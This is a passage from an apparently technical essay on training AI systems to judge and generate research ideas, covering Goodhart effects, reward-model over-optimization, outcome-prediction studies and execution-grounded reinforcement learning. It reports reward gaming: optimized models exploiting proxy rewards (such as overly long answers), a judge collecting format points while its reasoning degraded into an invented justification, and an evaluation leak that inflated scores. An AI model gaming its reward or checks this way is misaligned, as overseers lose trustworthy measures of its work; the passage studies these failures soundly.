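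The effect of a bias against one kind of idea likewise grows as selection gets stricter. Suppose that 20% of ideas are highly novel and just as good on average as the others, but that the judge subtracts one standard deviation of true value from their scores and is otherwise perfect. If a funder accepts the top half of ideas by score, 8% of the accepted ones are novel. The share falls to 3% if it accepts only the top 10%, and to about 1% if it accepts only the top 1%. The penalty is the same in each case, but it excludes a larger share of deserving novel ideas as the bar rises, because ideas thin out faster toward the top of the distribution.

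### When a few large errors decide the winner

In the best-of-1,000 example, bias wastes a third of the selection pressure, but choosing from more ideas always helps. The benefit of more ideas depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. An idea then needs both high value and a favourable error to get a very high score.

Other error distributions have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are uncommon but far more frequent than under a bell curve. For example, a judge might greatly overrate the occasional proposal that claims to have already confirmed its own hypothesis. Suppose one idea in a thousand has this flaw, and the undeserved bonuses are so large and varied that the idea with the largest bonus always wins, whatever its true value. Then whenever the pool contains a flawed idea, the winner is no better on average than an idea picked at random.

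| Ideas screened | Winner's quality, bell-curve errors only | Winner's bias, bell-curve errors only | Winner's quality with rare large errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 0.00 |

A small pilot would probably miss the flaw, because it makes almost no difference in a pool of ten ideas. A pool of 10,000 almost certainly contains a flawed idea, and the gain in quality disappears.

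Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let the score be $V + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $V$ and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Then, as the required score $t$ rises,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \geq t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

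so the selected ideas end up no better than the average idea. If the error has a light enough tail and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected ideas instead grows without limit.

Developers often try to prevent this by penalizing the trained model for drifting from its starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat such a penalty. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, one output in a million has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 2,000. A model that raises the frequency of such outputs to one in a thousand increases its average reward by about 2, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. Choosing the best of 1,000 ideas has a divergence of 5.9,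 about a thousand times as much.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined gave scores that looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were light-tailed too. But neither model was trained to judge research, and the reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. They point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. Tong and colleagues use a tournament win rate, which is bounded between 0 and 1, so a single flawed idea can't dominate the average reward. However, that idea can still win all its comparisons and get the highest reward in its group, and GRPO would then make similar ideas more likely.

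### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this kind of failure using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels and optimized against the proxies. They could then check every result with the gold model.

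The gold score at first rose along with the proxy score and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-$n$ selection, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or about the best of 1,400 answers, and the gain falls back to zero at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

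They suggest that the two constants reflect different problems. Ordinary noise lowers $\alpha$, as in the best-of-1,000 example, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make it fall. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are better within the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the optimized model then writes answers far longer than anyone wants.

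Larger proxies and more labels reduced over-optimization. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Collecting new labels during training should help more. If training has $k$ equal stages with a new proxy for each, the formula predicts an extra $\beta d \log k$ in the gold score, assuming the constants stay the same. New labels correct the proxy where it had no data, but they don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

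The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. For research taste, that gap includes the experts' shared bias. If a developer plotted the same curve with a panel of experts as the gold standard, the curve could keep rising while the ideator moved towards ideas that the whole panel overrates. New labels from the same panel would not help, because they would have the same bias.

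Later work has extended the curves to other methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they found that the gain grows roughly in proportion to

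$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They proved that no method can beat this rate in a simplified model. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Because of the logarithm, the gain grows slowly as labels are added. Tong and colleagues' 720,341 pairs are 360 times as many as 2,000, but by this formula they would support a gain only about a third larger, all else being equal. The model assumes that labels are the gold reward plus random noise, with no shared bias, so real expert labels would probably do worse.

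Developers can also train several reward models and trust a high score only when all of them give one. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles, or similar cautious adjustments, reduced over-optimization. This works for errors that differ between the models. But if all the models learn from the same experts, they'll all learn the experts' shared bias, and comparing their scores won't reveal it.

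A cautious way of combining scores can strengthen the discount for novelty. Suppose three reward models give a familiar idea scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unusual one 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. The unusual idea has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but an ensemble that uses the lowest score ranks the familiar idea higher, 0.9 against 0.4. The unusual idea's scores vary more because the models were trained on few ideas like it, so a rule that penalizes variation also tends to penalize novelty.

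### How favoured ideas become training labels

A judge trained on past decisions can influence the decisions that later judges learn from. Funders and researchers pursue the ideas it scores highly, and those ideas become papers that others can cite and that the next judge trains on. If the first judge wrongly rejects an idea, that idea may never become a paper, and the next judge's training data would then contain no evidence of the mistake. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists gave up between a third and a half of their rejected projects.

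Science had a version of this loop long before AI. Well-known scientists get more credit for comparable work, which makes them better known still. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect. *Need or Reputation?* also cites evidence that winning grants early leads to more funding later, regardless of merit.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a small preference could build up. Suppose that each generation of proposals has the same mix of novel and conventional ideas as the accepted work of the generation before. If a novel idea has only $\rho$ times a conventional idea's chance of acceptance, the ratio of novel to conventional ideas after $k$ generations is

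$$o_k = o_0\,\rho^k$$

If novel ideas start at 20% and $\rho = 0.8$, their share falls to about 8% after five generations and under 3% after ten. A human research community has some protection against this because new people arrive with their own ideas and, as Wang and colleagues found, good novel work is eventually well cited. An AI system with a new generation every few months would go through several before those citations arrived.

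There is evidence for each link in this loop, but the whole loop, with trained judges in it, is still a prediction. The nearest test is *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a simulation in which artificial agents develop theories and learn from each other, with an adjustable preference for theories that have already succeeded. A strong preference made the agents converge on a few theories. This was effective at removing the worst theories, but the best quarter became worse because the agents explored too narrowly to find better ones. A research group that wants a few excellent ideas should worry about this even if the average quality of its ideas is rising.

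The direct remedy is to reward or require diversity. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that sampling at a different temperature, or asking the model to write as a mixture of different people, can make its ideas crowd together less. Such methods widen the range of candidates, but a judge that marks down novel ideas may still reject the added ones. The problem also does not depend on expert opinion, since *REI* (2026) found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of proposed methods when the reward came from measured results.

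A diversity rule therefore has to apply to the selection as well. A developer could reserve a place for the best novel idea, however low its score. In the earlier example, the best of 800 conventional ideas has an expected value of about 3.2, and the best of 200 novel ones about 2.7, because there are fewer of them. Reserving the place lowers quality by about half a standard deviation if the judge's discount was a mistake, and by about one and a half if novel ideas are one standard deviation worse on average. In return, the developer would get evidence about whether the discount is justified, because the reserved ideas would produce results that the judge would otherwise have prevented.

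### What experts know about their own field

All of these remedies treat a preference as an error, but some of it may be knowledge. Most unusual ideas fail, and a reviewer who doubts them may be right. A well-known author's name can also be useful evidence about the parts of a paper that a reviewer has no time to check. (It is no use for comparing ideas from one ideator, which all have the same author.)

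Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, used data on almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health to try to separate knowledge from favouritism in grant decisions. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good applicants are cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse relatedness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

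In the 2013 draft of the study, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality would. Reviewers favoured their own area, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones there. If committees had treated related applicants like everyone else, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The published version describes the advantage of expertise over bias as weak, and the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at about 3%.

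Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite preference. Their evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point out of ten between the closest and most distant proposals. The setting may explain this, since those evaluators worked alone and didn't know whose proposals they were reading, whereas the NIH reviewers knew the applicants and argued for them in committee. If so, developers might get the best labels from close experts who don't know whose proposals they are scoring. Boudreau and colleagues also found signs that such experts ranked the strongest proposals more meaningfully than a larger, less specialized group did. Developers would still need to adjust these experts' scores for severity, or a judge trained on them would learn to prefer ideas whose assigned reviewers happened to work in another field.

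The 3% estimate has its own weakness. Danielle Li measured an application's quality by the publications and citations that resulted from it. If the reviewers and the researchers who later cited the work shared a preference for fashionable topics, the calculation would count that preference as expertise.

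## Learning to predict which idea will win an experiment

Experimental results can reveal a preference that reviewers share with the people who later cite the work, at least for ideas meant to improve a measurable score. Published papers report many thousands of such results, so a developer can hide the results of two ideas and train a judge to predict which one won. This way of training on outcomes takes the fewest resources, because other people have already run the experiments.

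### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

The method is only worthwhile if outcomes differ from the opinions that a developer could collect instead. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured this difference in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, a randomized experiment in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored proposals written by NLP researchers and by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. In the new one, 43 researchers each carried out one proposal, drawn at random from their preferred topics. People had written 19 of the proposals and the agent had written 24, and the researchers did not know whether theirs came from a person or the agent.

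They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives mean scores out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
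| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The LLM's ideas started out ahead of the human ideas on all four scores but dropped significantly more on each. The human ideas finished ahead on all four, though with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. For most scores, an idea's rating before execution correlated only weakly with its rating afterwards. Among the LLM's ideas, excitement ratings before and after execution were negatively correlated.

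A reward model fitted to the first set of ratings would have learned to prefer the LLM's proposals. The reviewers' comments suggest that those ratings were too high because, before execution, reviewers often assumed a method would work and scored how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. In six LLM projects the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusion.

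All the ideas concerned prompting (ways of wording instructions to a language model), so the gap may be different for ideas on other topics. Another 23 recruits dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons. The later scores are still opinions, although the people giving them had seen the results.

### Building pairs from published results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a judge on measured results. They collected conference papers in NLP, machine learning, computer vision and robotics, and had a language model extract the research goal, the competing methods and their scores. They paired methods only within the same paper, because test conditions may differ between papers. They labeled each pair, such as two jailbreaking methods, with the method that won on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer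 than three benchmarks. They took the description of an older method from the paper that introduced it, because a newer paper may describe it briefly or unfairly.

This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training data cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. They found wrong labels in 11% of the sampled pairs in the first round of cross-checking and in 2.5% in the fourth.

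The finished system has two parts. A search agent finds earlier papers relevant to the two ideas or their components, summarizes them and discards the irrelevant ones. GPT-4.1, further trained on the 6,000 pairs, then reads the goal, the ideas and the summaries and predicts which idea will win. The summaries helped only when they covered whole papers. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without the further training was right 42% of the time with no summaries, 53% with summaries of whole papers and 39% when only the abstracts were used.

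The full system scored 77.0%, compared with 51.4% before training. As in the citation tests of Tong and colleagues, a prediction counted only if it was right with the two ideas presented in both orders, so some of the gain may again come from more consistent answers. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which somewhat understates their performance, since guessing would score only 25% under this rule.

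The same training helped the older GPT-3.5 Turbo much less, raising its accuracy from 45.0% to 53.7%. This suggests the training mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows about research. Teaching GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering left its accuracy at 48%. Gong and colleagues found a similar result when they predicted journal tiers.

### Against 25 researchers

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics such as reasoning and AI agents, to predict the winners of 45 test pairs. The researchers, 68% of whom had published on their assigned topic, spent 9.1 minutes on a typical prediction and gave a written reason for each.

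| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of the five experts on the topic | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained system | 29 (64.4%) |

The system's lead over the majority is seven pairs. Two equally good predictors with unrelated errors would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The system's lead over the best experts is just two pairs, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same 45 pairs, which makes them look more accurate than they are. The system also had to choose the right idea in both orders of presentation, while the experts answered only once.

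The experts' votes also say something about shared bias. An individual expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time. If all five had been tossing coins, the figure would have been 69%. So the experts agreed with each other more than chance would explain, yet their majority was right only about half the time. This is the pattern that a shared bias produces. (The sample is small, and the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.)

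The bias may be toward mathematically complex ideas. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more complex idea had lost, and these pairs often misled the experts but not the system.

This comparison provides half of what is needed to test whether a system trained to imitate experts can predict results better than they do. It measures how well a panel predicts real results, but the system learned from those results rather than from the panel's opinions.

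### Checks for shortcuts

A new paper's own method usually beats the older methods it is compared with, so a judge could score well by recognising which idea is new. Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer or the older idea had won, and accuracy was about the same in both groups. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead the system, but the system had a slight bias towards longer descriptions.

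Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest how the ideas the system preferred differed from those it rejected, and kept 289 suggestions that they could test. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had the suggested feature, and 68.5% when the losing idea had it. For 34 of the features, including being more complex and being more specialized, the second figure was below 62%. They conclude that the system is generally robust, but the gap of 13 points suggests that it relies on these features to some extent. Some of the features may be legitimate evidence, since a method designed for one kind of task probably does win more often on benchmarks for that task.

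The hardest test used 35 unpublished prompting ideas from the same line of work as Si and colleagues' study, about half of them written by an LLM. Researchers had already implemented the ideas, and the system had to predict whether each one beat its baseline. Excluding ties, the system got 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This test is the closest to how a research group would use such a system, because published papers leave out most ideas that failed.

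### A smaller judge trained on leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried the same task with Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for one graphics processor. They drew 11,488 pairs of ideas, each with a winner on one benchmark, from 724 NLP leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website (since closed) that ranked published methods by benchmark score.

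They trained the model in two ways. In the direct method, the model reads the goal and the two ideas and outputs the winner without any written reasoning. Gong and colleagues' evaluator predicts journal tiers in a similar way.

In the reasoning method, the model first learns to imitate 170 explanations of why one method beat another, taken from papers. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, using variants of GRPO. It gets 3 points for naming the right winner and loses 3 for naming the wrong one, with up to a point added or subtracted for format. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right with the two ideas shown in both orders (chance is again 25%).

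| Judge | NLP pairs (869) | Pairs from other fields (705) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct method | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning method | 71.4% | 49.1% |

In NLP, the small trained model is well ahead of GPT-5, but its lead nearly disappears in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The pairs from other fields are also harder, because they include close calls that Mule and colleagues left out of the NLP set. The harder pairs can't fully explain the smaller lead, since GPT-5 lost 15 points between the two sets and the directly trained model lost 31. Much of what the model learned was probably specific to NLP. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best version reached 67.5%, about ten points below their much larger system.

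The 77.1% is also weaker evidence of foresight than the corresponding figure from Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas separate from the training ideas, but both sets cover the same years. Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may include some of the papers that reported the results. The model's poor score before Mule and colleagues trained it shows that it couldn't use any memory of those papers at first, but their training may have taught it to. Leaderboards also compare scores from different papers, so a win may reflect a larger underlying model or a bigger budget rather than a better idea.

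The written reasoning was often poor. When Mule and colleagues skipped the 170 explanations and started with reinforcement learning, the model stopped giving reasons but still received the points for format. When they added a penalty for short answers, it repeated the same few sentences, though its accuracy was still 72.7%. The version in the last row of the table shortened its explanations over time and eventually called one idea better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. As with Tong and colleagues' judge, the reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

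### What current models predict without this training

The untrained models in these studies are now old. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent ones on 269 proposed changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Given the current program, its score and the proposed change, including the new code, each model predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, with an $R^2$ of 0.13.

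An $R^2$ of 0.49 is a correlation of 0.70. The selection formula used earlier for judges of varying accuracy implies that picking Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would give, on average, 70% of the gain from picking the best one. That would be very useful for deciding what to run first. But the $R^2$ for Opus 5.5 varied between tasks, from 0.39 on identifying dog breeds to 0.94 on classifying toxic comments. All five models also underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. A developer would therefore find it hard to identify a rare big improvement from the predicted sizes alone.

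These were small changes to existing programs, and Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of them to make the score worse. Both facts probably make prediction easier here than choosing between two serious research proposals. Still, general-purpose models can now do at least part of this task without training on outcomes, so the gain from such training may be smaller than it was for GPT-4.1.

### Anthropic's comparison with hindsight

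Most research decisions are about what to do next in a project already under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) compares models with researchers on these decisions. Anthropic looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

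The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the later Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%. Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment, because it used moments when the researcher had chosen badly. The test is better evidence that newer models do better than older ones. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

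Suppose one model had both success rates, 64% after a poor human choice and 20% after a strong one. It would win more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. That seems unlikely at a leading laboratory.

The scores also reflect a judge's assessment rather than an experimental outcome, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge compared a step with known consequences to one whose consequences it had to imagine. In the main test this favours the model, because the researcher's choice had visibly gone wrong. The judge also came from the same family as the models it was judging.

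### What beating experts amounts to

The experts in Wen and colleagues' test worked under conditions unlike those of their own research. A researcher deciding whether to spend three months on an idea would read for days, ask colleagues and perhaps run a pilot, whereas these experts spent nine minutes on two summaries. Most judged ideas in their own specialty, but the specialties were broad, and someone can publish on "reasoning" without knowing the particular methods in a pair. The system had also been trained on 6,000 examples of the task with the answers. A fairer test would first give the experts a few hundred pairs with the answers, because people may also get better at such predictions with feedback.

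In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave their experts much better conditions. They paid 24 specialists to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave each one a machine-learning problem and 40 hours on a graphics processor. The specialists designed experiments, an AI coding agent ran them, and the specialists interpreted the results. Models worked under the same limits. To reach a comparable score, the best specialist on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

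This makes it harder to attribute the models' success to the experts being hurried. However, the task in *TasteVal* is to run a series of experiments and learn from each one, so the models' advantage may not come from predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, on 1,173 of the experiments. The models had closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of predicting that the previous score would repeat and the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows.

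In all of these tests, someone else had chosen the problem. The two ideas in each of Wen and colleagues' pairs share a research goal, so a judge trained on them never learns whether that goal was worth pursuing. It can predict which of two jailbreaking methods will succeed more often, but it can't judge whether to work on jailbreaks at all. Jaffe and Sherburn also say they don't measure the choice of problems. If taste means judging which ideas are worth pursuing, picking benchmark winners is one part of it, probably the easiest to measure.

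In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models each read seven recent NLP papers and proposed their own small experiments, five at a time. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked the five by how much they were worth running. Another AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' probabilities were moderately informative, with a mean squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such experiments passed.

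The models' rankings were less impressive. The experiment a model ranked highest was the one three AI auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, and the auditors may not value the same experiments a researcher would.

The models also tended to rank highly the experiments that they expected to succeed. First choices passed their thresholds 47% of the time and last choices 29%. This is sensible if the aim is a better score, but not if the aim is to learn something. The information that a yes-or-no experiment is expected to provide is

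$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of success. An experiment with even odds provides one bit, and one with a 95% chance of success provides only 0.29. A research group could use the same judge to find likely winners or to find experiments with uncertain results, and the two lists would look very different. Greenblatt's suggestion of skipping experiments whose result is close to certain needs the second list, but labels that record only which idea won can't show which of the uncertain questions matter.

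## Reinforcement and search on the results of executed experiments

The judges in the last section learned from experiments that other people had chosen to run and publish. An ideator can learn from its own proposals if an automated system runs them and returns their scores. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tried two ways of learning from it. Evolutionary search puts earlier ideas and their scores into the ideator's prompt without changing the model. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt.

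### From a written idea to a score

The ideator reads a working program and describes, in ordinary language, a change that might improve it. A coding model writes ten versions of the change in parallel, with up to two chances to revise any version that doesn't fit the program. The first version that fits runs on a GPU cluster, which returns the benchmark score.

Si and colleagues applied this loop to two problems in language-model research. In the pre-training problem, the ideator has to find faster ways to train a small, 124-million-parameter model to predict web text. In the post-training problem, it has to improve on GRPO for teaching a larger model mathematics. The team locked the evaluation code for both problems after some changes made during development raised the pre-training score by letting the model see the words it was supposed to predict.

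An idea's score also depends on which model codes it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 coded the same ideas.

### Search with the results in the prompt

In each round, the ideator proposes 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training. In the second round, half are variations on earlier ideas that beat the baseline, and half are new ideas unlike a sample of those it has already tried. The share of variations then grows each round. The table shows the best results from ten rounds.

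| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human entry for post-training was the best student's result on the same problem, which was an assignment in a Stanford graduate course. The search beat it by 0.6 points, but it chose its best idea from hundreds using the same validation score that the table reports, so part of that lead may be luck. The human entry for pre-training came from a public speed competition, and the best result from search was more than nine times slower. People had been improving entries there since 2024, so it is a much harder comparison than a course assignment.

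Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best post-training recipe early. The recipe dropped GRPO's clipping rule and a related correction, and it reached the 69.4% score after precise tuning of its settings. Later rounds built on the same finding but did not beat that score. About 41% of Sonnet's ideas only changed settings, and the best of its other ideas reached 67.4%. In pre-training, the best idea came from Claude Opus 4.5 and combined several changes to the network's design.

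The feedback helped GPT-5 on the pre-training problem, where search beat the same number of independent proposals from the second round onward. But only Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

### Reinforcement raised the average but not the best

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward for each idea was its measured score, or zero if its code failed. In each round, the model wrote 256 ideas for the post-training task or 128 for the pre-training task, all from the same prompt.

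The average reward in post-training rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. In pre-training, where the reward is 1 divided by the model's final prediction error, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best reward in each round went up and down without a clear trend.

At the start of pre-training, 51 of the ideator's 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalization step for another or averaging the model's weights over training. By the end, 119 of the 128 were. This narrowing of an ideator's proposals to a few safe ideas is called diversity collapse. The ideator's written reasoning also became much shorter. Ideas with long reasoning had failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated, so shorter reasoning earned more reward.

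### Why rewarding the average has this effect

The reported errors imply a pre-training reward of 0.307 for the unmodified baseline (error 3.255) and 0.318 for the best idea found by search (error 3.141). An idea that fails to run earns zero. The best idea therefore earns only 0.011 more than an idea that changes nothing important, while a coding failure loses about 0.31. An ideator that maximizes its average reward should propose the best idea only if the code for that idea works at least 96% of the time.

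GRPO's normalization doesn't correct this. Suppose that in a group of eight ideas, three fail, four match the baseline and one is as good as the best idea from search. The average reward is 0.193, close to the real average at the start of training. Each failure gets an advantage of −1.29, each ordinary idea gets +0.76, and the outstanding idea gets +0.83. The ideator learns to avoid failures, but training reinforces a breakthrough barely more than an idea that makes no difference.

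Fewer coding failures could explain the whole rise in the average, even if the ideas did not improve. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the pre-training averages would mean that 63% of ideas ran successfully at the start and 80% at the end.

The post-training reward separates good ideas from ordinary ones more clearly, since 69.4% is far above the 48.0% baseline. However, a risky idea that reaches 69.4% but runs only half the time averages 34.7%, well below a safe idea that always matches the baseline.

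Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem and stopped each one early because they saw no clear gain:

- They added earlier ideas and their results to the prompt.
- They rewarded longer responses, which kept the reasoning long but stopped the total reward from rising.
- They penalized ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. This kept the wording varied, but the scores were not markedly better than in the main run.

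Researchers could respond to the collapse by changing the objective or by building a better coding model. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this choice to test research taste, asking models to pick the next step from the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the learning objective, while GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to improve the coding model. The test counts the second answer as correct because it was the original authors' direction. A better coding model would remove much of the penalty on complicated ideas. But the objective would still favour a reliable small gain over a rare large one, so Opus 4.5's answer also seems reasonable.

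### Rewarding the best result instead

Someone looking for a discovery needs one excellent idea and can throw the rest away. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) shows how to train for this directly, using an objective called max@k, the expected reward of the best of $k$ attempts:

$$\text{max@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1, \ldots, R_k)\big]$$

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use a smoother alternative, the entropic objective, in a method called TTT-Discover. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes it, for attempts from a given starting point, as

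$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, $J_\beta$ is the ordinary average reward. As $\beta$ grows, $J_\beta$ approaches the highest reward the model can reach. The following example compares a safe type of idea that always earns 0.5 with a bold type that earns 1 in one attempt out of ten and 0 otherwise.

| Objective | Safe ideas | Bold ideas |
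|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 5$ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Entropic, $\beta = 10$ | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Best of 8 attempts | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Best of 64 attempts | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The ideator would learn to give up bold ideas if it were trained to maximize average reward, but would learn to prefer them if it were trained on the entropic objective with $\beta = 5$ or rewarded for the best of eight attempts.

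The right $\beta$ changes during training. If it is too large early on, learning becomes unstable, and if it is too small later, minor improvements have little effect. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each group of attempts to keep the weights equally concentrated, about as much as if half of the attempts shared all the weight. It also stores earlier solutions and uses them as starting points, preferring those that have led to the best results so far and giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

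Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a competition to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Every version of the method made the same number of attempts, about 25,600.

| Training objective | Reuses earlier solutions? | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | No | 5,274 |
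| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Entropic, fixed $\beta$ | Yes | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adjusted $\beta$ | Yes | 1,203 |
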